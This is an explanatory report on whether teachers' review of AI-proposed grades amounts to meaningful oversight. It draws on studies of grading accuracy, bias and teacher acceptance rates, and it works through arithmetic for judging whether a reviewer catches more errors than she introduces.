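# Whether teacher review of AI-proposed grades remains meaningful oversight

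## How AI-proposed grades reach the teacher

AI grading tools read student work and propose a mark, called an AI-proposed grade, usually with a written comment. The grade usually has no effect until a reviewer, who is a teacher or teaching assistant, accepts, changes or rejects it. Any system in which a person must act before a machine's output takes effect is said to have a "human in the loop". Schwartz (2025), in *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, found that guides to good practice require a human in the loop whenever AI grades student work.

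*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces machine marking to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s. For most of the time since then, machines have coped with multiple-choice questions but struggled with essays. Earlier essay-scoring programs had to learn from answers that people had already marked. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, explains that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can work from a mark scheme and the student's text alone. One general model can therefore mark any assignment a teacher sets.

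It is less clear how many teachers grade this way. In a US survey from fall 2024, about a third of teachers used AI tools; of those, 13% used them to grade low-stakes assignments and 3% to grade high-stakes ones. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI for any part of their work rose to 61% in 2025, but that figure includes lesson planning and other uses besides grading.

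### One essay, from rubric to release

Suppose a student hands in a history essay through Canvas, Instructure's learning platform. Instructure made AI grading generally available in Canvas in April 2026, switched off by default. To use it, the teacher first needs a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the work with a description of each level of performance. One criterion might be "use of evidence", with ratings from "few or no sources" to "well-chosen sources that support every claim".

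Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* describes the remaining steps. The teacher opens the essay and clicks "Auto-Evaluate". The tool picks a rating and writes a comment for each criterion. The teacher can change any rating, edit any comment or reset them all before clicking "Submit Assessment". The student sees the evaluation with a label showing that it was AI-assisted.

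The tool grades only on what the rubric explicitly states. It does not verify facts, weigh the credibility of sources or check the word count, and Instructure warns that it has limited defences against attempts to manipulate it. An essay that confidently gives the wrong date for a treaty could receive full marks for evidence, and only the teacher could notice the error. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) found that a model's scores were not interchangeable with those of the teaching staff, even though both used the same criteria.

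The AI has already filled in every box when the teacher sees the screen. Instructure tells teachers that they must review and approve every entry before submitting, but they release the grade with the same click whether they have reread the essay or only glanced at the total.

### Who judges first

In Canvas, the AI proposes a grade and the teacher then reviews it. Heather Van Otterloo, who teaches middle-school English in Missouri, uses the same order for comments. She told Schwartz that she always looks over the AI tool's comments before students get them, and that giving feedback now takes her about half the time. Williamson, who is concerned with national examinations rather than classwork, sees two problems with this order. If a person reviews every response, the exam board gains no efficiency. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's mark may also drift towards it (anchoring) or approve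 it uncritically.

Some teachers score the work themselves before they see the AI's grade. Jen Roberts, an English teacher in San Diego with 180 students, reads a short paragraph and decides on a score, often from 1 to 4, then asks an AI tool to score it on the same criteria and write feedback. She pastes in the tool's praise if she gave a 4 and uses its criticism if she gave a 2 or a 3. She estimates that this saves up to 70 or 80% of her grading time, depending on the assignment, because she used to spend most of that time writing feedback rather than deciding the score. Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026) describes a similar feature in Google Classroom, in which the company's Gemini model drafts a private comment and the teacher decides the mark.

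AI can also act as a second marker. A person and the AI mark each script separately, and someone checks the script again if the two marks differ widely. Williamson says this design avoids anchoring, though whoever resolves the difference must be confident in weighing a human mark against a machine's. Because a person still marks every script in full, the design improves marking but doesn't reduce the human workload.

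Larger savings come from letting the AI mark everything and showing the teacher only the work that it flags. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes a workflow of this kind. After the first round of marking, a further AI pass compares answers across students and flags inconsistent scores, low confidence and feedback that the answer doesn't support. The instructor then reviews the flagged work. An unflagged script may reach the student without anyone having read it. Williamson worries that this is unfair, because people and machines will in practice apply slightly different criteria. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole means of determining a student's mark, which would seem to rule out leaving unflagged scripts to the AI in any qualification Ofqual regulates.

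### Checking a mark and checking a comment

A teacher can check a comment that the third paragraph has no evidence by reading that paragraph. To check a mark of 14 out of 20, she has to read the essay, compare it with the rubric and decide on a mark herself, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Two teachers can also write quite different comments that are both useful, and a reviewer can correct one sentence and keep the rest. Marks, however, are on a scale shared by the whole class, so a mark that looks reasonable on its own can still be unfair compared with another student's.

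A rubric narrows the difference by giving the teacher something to check the mark against. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. The teachers who were willing to accept AI marking required the model to have a rubric or marking criteria to follow. Even then, checking took time and knowledge of the subject, and schools varied widely in how much support they gave for it.

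The 19 teachers in Washington state who piloted a grading platform with Tian and colleagues valued its comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores. One of them, who taught marine biology, thought the feedback fairly accurate but could not see how the tool assigned scores to it. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), which draws on the same pilot, reports that the teachers often disregarded or adjusted the scores. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 18% judged the comments incorrect or misleading. One English teacher's students asked why such positive feedback came with such a low score.

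### What a reviewer should catch

Slips are the easiest errors to see. The platform in the Washington pilot marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a 10-point test, and it took points off for things not in the rubric. Errors like these turn up on scattered papers and tend to look odd as soon as someone reads the paper.

Consistent harshness or leniency is much harder to notice, because each mark can look reasonable on its own. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. All 12 tracked the human marks about equally well, with correlations between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. Scores shifted by as much as 133 points from one version of a model to the next, so a class could appear to get worse over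 a term when only the software had changed. Having the same model score an essay repeatedly doesn't solve this, because repetition makes the score more stable but not more accurate.

The size of the error depends on the model and its instructions. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-120B in some instances scored essays more than 1.5 points below human raters on a 5-point scale. Sapkota and Murshed tested six model configurations on a university discrete mathematics exam with about 28 students and found that grading with a strict prompt withheld credit for partly correct reasoning. A more generous prompt cut the average error of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the exam total from 12.66 points to 8.00, but it also lowered the correlation with the human totals from 0.58 to 0.34, so the ranking of students apparently got worse.

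AI can also grade some groups of students more harshly than others. Two researchers at the testing organisation ETS, whose work Schwartz describes, gave ChatGPT more than 13,000 essays that expert raters had already scored from 1 to 6. On average, it scored white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower than the experts did, and Asian American students 1.1 points lower. A teacher reading one essay at a time cannot detect a 0.2-point difference between groups.

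The AI also lacks the teacher's knowledge of the student. Van Otterloo gives the example of a pupil who is arguing about ketchup on hot dogs and suddenly mentions "Chicago-style". The AI treats this as a non sequitur, but she sees the connection and knows she needs to teach the pupil how to make it explicit. This sort of knowledge is a strong reason for having a teacher review the grades. But Roberts points out that teachers have favourites, and students they feel sorry for, so changing a mark based on knowledge of the student may introduce an error as well as correct one.

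### Two tests of leading models

An AI can also get the average mark right but be inaccurate at the ends of the scale. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, tested for this with 761 psychology essays that 125 undergraduates had written for formal assessment at three British universities. The researchers gave the essays to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, tried a range of prompts and kept the best one for each model. They compared the models' marks with those the universities had awarded, on a scale of 0 to 100.

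With the three models combined, the AI mark fell in the same degree class (first, upper second and so on) as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* summarises this as around half the time. But the figure is nearer 44% if every essay counts equally, because Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 of them.

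On average, every model scored several points below human markers on essays they had given 75, a solid first, and several points above them on essays they had given 50. The models also gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which had almost no bearing on the human marks. A second AI opinion would not have helped much, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. At least two of the three chose the same class for over 99% of essays.

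A mismatch between AI and human marks is not always an AI error, because human markers of essays often agree only moderately with one another. At Cambridge, agreement between AI and human marks came close to the level expected between two human markers, according to OpRaise. At the other two universities, it fell short of that level.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes an easier test. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, took about 45 minutes to mark 60 handwritten midterm papers from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. The exam was worth 20 marks, and the answers mixed Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, had already marked 35 of the papers without seeing any AI output. On the 20 papers used to measure agreement, AI and human totals had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line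 relationship.

Correlation ignores any constant difference, so an AI that added two marks to every human total would still score a perfect 1. In this case, the AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher than the human totals. For a single paper, the AI's total was expected to fall between about 0.7 marks below the human total and 2 above it. The pass mark was 10, so a student to whom the instructor gave 9.5 would pass if the AI added its average error.

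Even these figures make the AI look somewhat better than it was. AlGhamdi calculated them after comparing the AI and human marks and correcting 18 marks on individual questions. Seven of these were the AI's and eleven were human, and eight of the human marks were raised to match the AI's. On the other 15 papers, where no mark changed, the AI's grades were 1.18 marks too high in its first run and 1.37 too high in a second run a week later. The two samples differ in other ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap.

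The AI matched the instructor on multiple-choice questions 99 times in 100, and one of its rare errors was to credit an answer the student had crossed out. It also gave marks to written answers that contained the right keywords but not the explanation the question asked for, and in its feedback it treated those keywords as understanding. A reviewer who read only the feedback would have found the mark well supported. The AI did worst on drawings, where it matched the instructor exactly on 11 of 20.

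AlGhamdi let no AI grade into the official record without review. The system flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mostly because it had instructions to flag any total within two marks of a grade boundary. The review covered every grade report and every flag, and included a spot-check of at least one paper for each type of question. This review was the human check on the 25 papers that no person had marked from scratch.

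Vendors of commercial tools make the same promise. Instructure's *Speed meets substance* advertises AI grading that is "Human-in-the-loop by design", and Google says its drafting feature keeps teachers in control. The Cambridge researchers, who have doubts about the models, also want a human to determine the final mark in every case. With error rates like these, a student's protection depends on the assurance that a person checks every grade.

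## What counts as meaningful review of a grade

A school can promise that a teacher checks every grade without saying what checking involves. One teacher might reread each essay against the rubric, while another scrolls down a list of totals and clicks "submit". If the AI's marks are right, both methods produce the same grades, so the grades alone cannot show which teacher really checked them.

Review of a grade is meaningful if the reviewer would probably have changed the grade had it been wrong. This test is counterfactual because the grade may in fact be right, and approving a correct grade does not show whether the review was meaningful. For example, a teacher who approves a correct 14 out of 20 is rubber-stamping if she would also have approved a 9 for the same essay.

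Teachers are more likely to catch large errors than small ones. Most would notice a 4 where the essay deserved 14, but many might let a 12 through. To say a teacher would "probably" catch an error has to mean they would catch it at least more often than not, and a school would want better odds for a final exam than for weekly homework.

Other definitions are similar. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. The counterfactual test is narrower, and a student can apply it to a single grade by asking whether anyone would have noticed if the mark had been wrong.

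### What a reviewer needs

A teacher needs several things to catch and correct a wrong mark, and the simplest is the power to change it. Canvas lets teachers alter any rating before they submit, but that isn't always enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. Changing a mark would be a pseudo-option if the teacher's department restored the AI's mark every time.

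She also needs to see the student's work. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) points out that people often cannot verify a system's output independently, which leaves them dependent on it. A teacher who sees the mark and the comment but not the essay is in that position. The comment helps little because the same AI wrote it, and it can make an inflated mark look justified, as in AlGhamdi's exam.

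Access to the essay helps only a reviewer who could have marked it themselves. A teaching assistant who cannot say what separates a 12 from a 15 on the course has no grounds for changing either mark, even with an hour to read the essay.

The time a teacher needs to review a grade depends on what she is checking. EDPS gives the example of a photo of someone driving. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the person is driving, but needs longer to judge whether they are breaking the law. Similarly, a teacher can quickly check that the rubric scores add up, but needs longer to judge whether the evidence supports an essay's argument. With two minutes per essay, she might catch every addition error but very few of the arguments the AI misjudged.

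Finally, the teacher has to be willing to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this. Paperwork can also discourage overrides, though less strongly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave an output unchanged if they don't think they can explain the change well. A teacher who has to justify the marks she changes, but not the ones she accepts, has a reason to leave a doubtful mark alone.

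### How this compares with a general account of oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, wanted to know when human oversight of high-risk AI is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk. On their account, a person is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
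- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it;
- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Power and willingness closely match the first and last of these. Access to the student's work is part of epistemic access. Competence is not on the list because they treat it as something that helps a person meet the other conditions. They treat time similarly, since time pressure mainly reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, removes the power to act at all. For a school, it is more practical to list competence and time separately, because a head of department can find out whether a reviewer knows the subject and how many minutes she has per essay more easily than whether she has "epistemic access".

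The self-control condition covers lapses in attention, which the other conditions may not. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight becomes ineffective if the monitoring is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A teacher on her 140th essay of the weekend may have expertise, time and good intentions and still not take in what she is reading.

They also warn about people having to oversee a system that they use for their own decisions. Their example is a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI that ranks them. Most teachers who use AI grading have a similar conflict, because they use the tool to finish sooner but have to slow down to catch its errors.

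On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a teacher who had no chance to read the essays would not be fully responsible for the errors she let through. The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They say only that a person has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. To establish that its reviewers are effective, a school therefore has to find out whether they catch errors, rather than just check off the four conditions.

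### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that conditions like these achieve much. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", including European data-protection guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

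Green found three recurring requirements in these documents. The person must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. He argues that the first two do not reliably improve decisions and that the third is very hard to achieve. People often override the algorithm when it is right. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. People still rely too much on automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check.

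Not all of this applies to schools. Green says overseers face an almost impossible task because governments adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check them. Schools use AI grading mainly because it is faster. An English teacher can judge an essay well without it, so a lack of time is more likely to hinder review than a lack of ability. Green's evidence also comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. He mentions one encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

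Green's central point still applies to grading. A teacher who is allowed to change marks won't necessarily change the right ones. Green wants public agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The counterfactual test provides the definition he found missing, but a school that uses the test still has to produce this evidence.

### The arithmetic of a useful check

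Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, like spotting a tumour on a scan. A reviewer can go wrong in two ways: by leaving a wrong mark in place or by changing a correct one. Three numbers are enough to work out the result. Let *e* be the share of AI marks that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong marks that the reviewer corrects (the detection rate), and *f* the share of correct marks that she makes wrong (the false override rate). If she corrects properly every error she detects, then:

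Share of marks changed = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Share of marks wrong after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the share of wrong marks is *e*. Review therefore improves on the AI alone only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the AI marks 150 essays and gets 30 of them wrong, so that *e* is 20%. Two reviewers each change 30 marks. The first corrects all 30 errors, which leaves no wrong marks. The second corrects only 9 errors, a detection rate of 30%, and wrongly changes 21 of the 120 correct marks, a false override rate of 17.5%. That leaves 21 of the original errors and adds 21 new ones, for a total of 42 wrong marks, 12 more than if no one had reviewed the grades.

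Both reviewers accept 80% of the AI's marks, so the acceptance rate does not distinguish them. If the AI gets 30 marks wrong and a reviewer changes 30 marks, anywhere from 0 to 60 errors could remain. A very high acceptance rate is more informative if the AI is known to be unreliable. For example, a reviewer who changes only 3 of 150 marks can have corrected at most 3 of the 30 errors.

The formulas also show that a reviewer must be more careful to improve on a more accurate AI. Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong marks and wrongly changes 5% of correct ones. If the AI gets 20% of marks wrong, her review reduces that to 12%. If the AI gets only 5% wrong, her review raises that to nearly 7%, because she has fewer errors to fix and more correct marks to spoil.

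Doing better than the AI alone is a low bar for a teacher's review. If she would have got 10 of the 150 marks wrong on her own, and her review of the AI's marks leaves 20 wrong, she has improved on the AI, but the students are worse off than if she had graded without it. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the more demanding case in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

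The formulas count all errors equally, which can mislead. The second reviewer's 9 corrections might each have saved a student from wrongly failing, while the 21 new errors might each have shifted a mark by two points. Her review could then have done more good than harm. The formulas also treat every corrected mark as right, but a teacher who raises a 9 to 11 when the essay deserved 14 has only partly corrected the error.

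To measure *d* and *f*, a school has to know which marks were wrong. It could adapt a method that exam boards in England use to check their human examiners. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, explains that senior examiners mark some answers in advance and the board slips them into each examiner's workload, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner doesn't know which answers these are. If her mark is too far from the senior examiners' mark, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking.

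A school could mix wrong AI marks in with the real ones, count how many the teacher changes, and restore the proper marks before students see them. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which researchers showed deliberately wrong grades to more than 1,300 Greek teachers.

### Reviewers who are hard to classify

The table below shows the same calculation for five reviewers of the 150 essays. The numbers for the last two are averages because their results depend on chance.

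| Reviewer | Marks changed | Errors corrected | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong marks left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects some errors, spoils more marks | 30 | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| Changes no marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Changes a fifth of marks at random | 30 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Reads a random tenth and corrects every error there | 3 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

A teacher who reads everything and changes nothing may or may not be a good reviewer. In this example, she missed all 30 errors, however many hours she spent. But if the AI got only one mark in 200 wrong, and its errors were independent, a batch of 150 would have a 47% chance of containing no errors. If it contained none, she would be right to leave every mark alone, and her review would be meaningful as long as she would have caught an error had there been one.

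Some regulators would be suspicious of a teacher who accepts the AI's proposed grades too often. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too frequently. He objects that an algorithm so poor that people must regularly override it should be improved or no longer used.

A rule like that also rewards a reviewer who changes marks at random. A teacher who knows her changes are being counted can easily make some, and Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel "needed". In the table, every wrong mark she changes becomes right, which is more than a random reviewer would achieve. Even so, she makes the grades worse. She changes right and wrong marks at the same rate, so *d* equals *f*, and she can help only if the AI gets more than half of its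 marks wrong.

A reviewer who changed nine marks in ten at random would pass the counterfactual test, because she would probably have changed any given wrong mark. The test therefore also needs to require that the reviewer would probably have left the mark alone if it had been right.

Marks and comments need separate tests of whether a teacher has reviewed them. A teacher might rewrite a sentence in nearly every comment but never change a mark. The software's log might then list 140 of her 150 evaluations as edited, which looks diligent, but for the marks she is no different from a teacher who changes nothing. Whether she reviewed the comments depends on why she edited them. If the AI wrongly wrote that the third paragraph had no evidence, a teacher checking the comment against the essay would correct it, while one who was only softening the tone would miss the error.

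The teacher who reads a tenth of the essays closely has properly checked 15 grades and left 135 unchecked, so a promise that a teacher checks every grade would be false for those 135 students. Her reading could still protect them. If 30 of the 150 marks are wrong, a random sample of 15 will include at least one wrong mark about 97% of the time, and she could then re-mark the whole set. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from "systemic oversight", in which someone watches results across many cases and fixes the system or the way people use it.

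If an AI grades consistently harshly, the harshness hardly shows in any single mark, so catching it calls for systemic oversight. Sunkavalli found that recalibrating the AI with 30 to 100 essays that had trusted human marks was enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could remove.

### When more than one mark is right

So far this report has treated a mark as either right or wrong, which is nearly true in mathematics. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) puts the average chance of getting the grade the principal examiner would have given at about 96% in maths, but only 55 to 60% in history, English language and English literature. If every difference from the principal examiner counted as an error, England's trained examiners would get at least four in ten grades wrong in those subjects.

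Most of these differences are small. Rhead and colleagues found that even in English language and literature, the least consistent qualification, a candidate had a more than 95% chance of getting the principal examiner's grade or one next to it. They also note that exam boards record only one "definitive" mark for each answer, even where another would be legitimate, so their figures understate how often candidates receive a defensible result.

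Ofqual gives the example of an essay on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". One examiner gives it 7, another gives it 8, and neither has made an error. When a student challenges a result, the exam board must correct a wrong mark but should not replace one legitimate mark with another.

One workable definition is that a mark is wrong if it falls outside the range that competent markers would give after reading the essay and the rubric. On this definition, changing a 7 to an 8 may neither correct an error nor create one. It still lowers the acceptance rate, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by how much they change. Such changes can also be unfair. A teacher who raises only her favourite students from 7 to 8 gives every student a defensible mark but treats the class unequally.

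The definition does not work if the markers barely agree. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI marking, reports that human markers' rankings of one set of short physics essays had an average correlation of 0.054, where 0 means no relationship.

When markers disagree this much, the acceptable range covers almost every mark, so hardly any AI mark could count as wrong. In the physics comparison, giving the AI sample answers also brought its marks closer to the human average but did not improve its ranking of the essays. The problem there is the task and its marking standard, which no reviewer can fix by correcting grades one at a time.

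A mark can also be wrong because it contradicts the rubric, as some did in the Washington pilot. A single reviewer can show this kind of error using the rubric and the student's work, without asking what mark other markers would have given.

But rubrics don't settle every disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8. They agreed that the candidate had reached the right result on both parts of the question. But the candidate had applied the substance of a legal rule without citing its section number. One examiner treated this omission as decisive, while the other two took off only part of the credit. A mark of 4 would fall between their marks but match neither view of the omission. A reviewer couldn't say which marks were wrong until the examiners decided how much credit the omission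 should lose.

In a classroom, the teacher or her department can usually make that decision, because they wrote the rubric. They can also decide how far a mark may differ from their own before it counts as wrong, say by more than one point out of 20. They need to do both before they look at the reviewer's changes. Otherwise almost any approved mark can be defended afterwards as one of several acceptable marks.

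## How often teachers change what the AI proposes

Grading platforms can log every change a teacher makes to the AI's output, so acceptance rates are much easier to collect than detection rates. Studies of teachers using these tools in real courses mostly report acceptance rates, which vary widely.

Studitory, an Australian website with more than 5,700 registered high-school students, marks practice answers for the exams that decide university entry in New South Wales. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people overrode 92 of 3,166 AI-marked answers, or 2.9%. The system can mark without live supervision, so many of the other marks may have stood because nobody looked at them. Xu and colleagues warn against treating a missing override as agreement.

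Instructors who tried CoGrader, a tool for grading university project reports, changed far more of what the AI proposed. They adjusted or overrode 64% of its scores and comments (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *CoGrader*, 2025). The tool gives them several chances to do so. They choose the criteria, review the AI's first scores, pick a few reports as benchmarks and have the AI reassess the rest against those. They also judge qualities such as originality, which language models assess poorly. This was a small study of a new tool, so the instructors may have paid closer attention than they would at the end of a long term.

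The gap between 3% and 64% may be due more to differences in the tasks and the software than to how carefully people checked. Readers can interpret such a rate only if they know what the AI proposed, what the reviewer had already decided, and what happened if the reviewer did nothing.

### Comments on short answers

The study with the most teachers covers comments rather than grades. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Tutoria, a feedback platform. The logs contained 1,349 AI-written comments on short answers, mostly in school chemistry and university computer science, along with the versions that 117 teachers sent. The teachers sent 1,050 of the comments (77.8%) unchanged.

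The 77.8% does not measure how often teachers accept AI-proposed grades, because the AI proposed none. Before the AI wrote anything, the teacher tagged the answer, or parts of it, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The AI then wrote a comment based on this tag, the question and the student's answer. The teacher had therefore already made the judgement on which a grade depends, and the AI only had to put it into words. A teacher who has just tagged an answer as incorrect often has no reason to change a comment that explains what is missing.

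When teachers edited a comment, they typically shortened it, from an average of 48 words to 41. The meaning stayed much the same, with edited versions scoring 0.88 against the originals on a measure where 1 means identical. Borchers and colleagues say these revisions often compressed the comments rather than corrected them. Such an edit is weak evidence that the teacher checked the comment against the student's work.

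A few edits were clearly more substantial. One teacher replaced an AI comment congratulating a student on a correct statement with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another teacher kept the AI's verdict but added a warning about possible plagiarism, which was not in the AI's feedback.

Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict which comments teachers would edit. The models used only the AI's text, not the student's answer, so they could not check whether a comment was accurate. The best model scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, though with a wide margin of error. Teachers therefore seem to have made some edits because of how the comments were written.

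Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their comments, while the tenth who edited most revised about two-thirds. According to the paper's discussion, more than half of the teachers never edited, but by its own count 60 of the 117 made at least one edit, which leaves 57, or 49%, who made none.

Many of those 57 teachers probably had very little to review, so they may not have been rubber-stamping. Teachers averaged 11.5 comments each, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few handled very large numbers and most handled fewer than the average. A teacher who changes 22% of comments, the rate for the whole group, has a 47% chance of changing none of her first three and an 8% chance of changing none of her first ten. The few heavy users also have the most influence on the 77.8% figure, because it counts comments and not teachers.

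Borchers and colleagues caution that a teacher who accepts a comment does not necessarily agree with it or trust it. The teacher may be short of time, think the comment suits that particular student, or decide that editing it isn't worth the effort. They firmly conclude, however, that most of what the AI writes by default reaches the student, whether or not teachers read it carefully.

*Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the same platform with 65 higher-education instructors. It found that the AI helped them give more detailed, personalised feedback in less time. Borchers and colleagues cite it as evidence that teachers often forward AI feedback with little or no change. The two studies may not be independent, because the 1,349 comments include logs from earlier controlled studies of Tutoria.

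### The FeedbackWriter trial

In Tutoria, the teacher judged the answer and the AI explained the judgement. In FeedbackWriter, a tool developed at the University of Michigan, the AI also judges the answer. Lu, Ju and colleagues tested it in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026).

The course set two essays, each with a rubric of about 35 items. One item required the student to explain that consumers and producers share the burden of a tax. For every item, the AI highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The assistant could reverse the judgement by clicking a checkbox. Students received feedback on a first draft, then submitted a revised version that counted towards their grade.

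Lu and colleagues randomly split the assistants and their sections into two groups. One group used FeedbackWriter for the first essay, while the other used the same interface without the AI. The groups swapped for the second essay.

The assistants kept 21,523 of the AI's judgements (88.7%) and reversed 2,747 (11.3%). The exact rate is uncertain because the paper's averages per essay add up to only about 1,990 reversals, or 8%. Lu and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that the assistants did not accept suggestions blindly. The university's own account, Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, describes the corrections as "underscoring the importance of human oversight".

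The reversals show that the assistants looked at some of the AI's proposals. The setting was favourable, because the assistants had been hired competitively, had earned an A or A+ in the course, had taken a semester of training in giving feedback, and met weekly to agree on standards. But the reversals don't show whether the assistants reviewed the other 88.7%, and the design of the screen is relevant to that question.

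### Empty boxes and filled-in verdicts

FeedbackWriter left the comment and score boxes empty. To send a comment, an assistant had to click to insert the AI's draft or a stock comment from an earlier semester, or write one. Lu and colleagues chose this design to discourage over-reliance. The assistants inserted 3,141 AI comments and 1,348 stock ones. They edited 806 of these inserted comments and sent the rest, about 82%, unchanged, which is close to the rate in Tutoria.

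For the judgements, the AI's verdict on each item was already on the screen, with a colour to show whether the essay had met the requirement, and it stood unless the assistant changed it. The 88.7% therefore combines verdicts that assistants checked and agreed with and any they skipped, and a log of clicks cannot separate the two.

Assistants could correct the AI's choice of highlighted sentences, and they moved a highlight 11 times across 703 essays. This doesn't mean the AI picked the right sentences in every other case, because the assistants explained in interviews that they saw little point in fixing a highlight once they had found the passage they needed. They had more reason to correct the AI's verdicts, which they used to assign scores.

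In the same interviews, all the assistants said they judged each item themselves before checking the AI's verdict. If they did this consistently, the 88.7% would mostly reflect real agreement. But the evidence is their own account, given to the researchers who built the tool, and the AI's verdict was visible beside the essay the whole time.

One assistant's remark is also hard to reconcile with the claim. She preferred the AI to be too strict rather than too lenient, because if it wrongly passed an item, "I might skip over something." A reviewer who always judged first would have less reason to worry about a lenient AI. Several others shared her preference, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that assistants found it harder to notice when the AI had wrongly marked an item as met than when it had wrongly marked one as missing. If so, the review caught wrongly denied credit more reliably than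 wrongly given credit.

### Why the reversals fell

On the first essay, assistants reversed an average of 4.74 of the AI's judgements per first draft and 4.38 per final draft. On the second essay, they reversed an average of 0.67 and 0.77. Each essay had about 35 items, so the share of the AI's judgements they kept rose from roughly 87% to 98%.

Lu and colleagues credit the rubrics. They had worked with the instructors to spell out what each item required, and the instructors thought the second essay's rubric was more straightforward and better broken down. One item had originally asked students to discuss the policy choices covered in class, which an AI could hardly assess without knowing what the class had covered. The new version asked for at least two policies and listed the acceptable ones. An AI should make fewer mistakes with such a list, so assistants who were checking carefully would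 have less to correct.

People may also stop checking a tool they find mostly right, which would produce the same fall. But the simplest version of that explanation, that trust grew with use, does not fit the design. The groups swapped, so the assistants who used the AI on the second essay had not used it on the first. Growing trust should also have lowered the rate within each group, but the rate hardly moved between the first and final drafts, and in the second group it rose slightly.

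Because of the swap, the difference could also be that the second group was less inclined to reverse anything. Each group had only five or six people, and the Tutoria logs show how much reviewers can differ. The second group may also have heard from colleagues that the AI was usually right.

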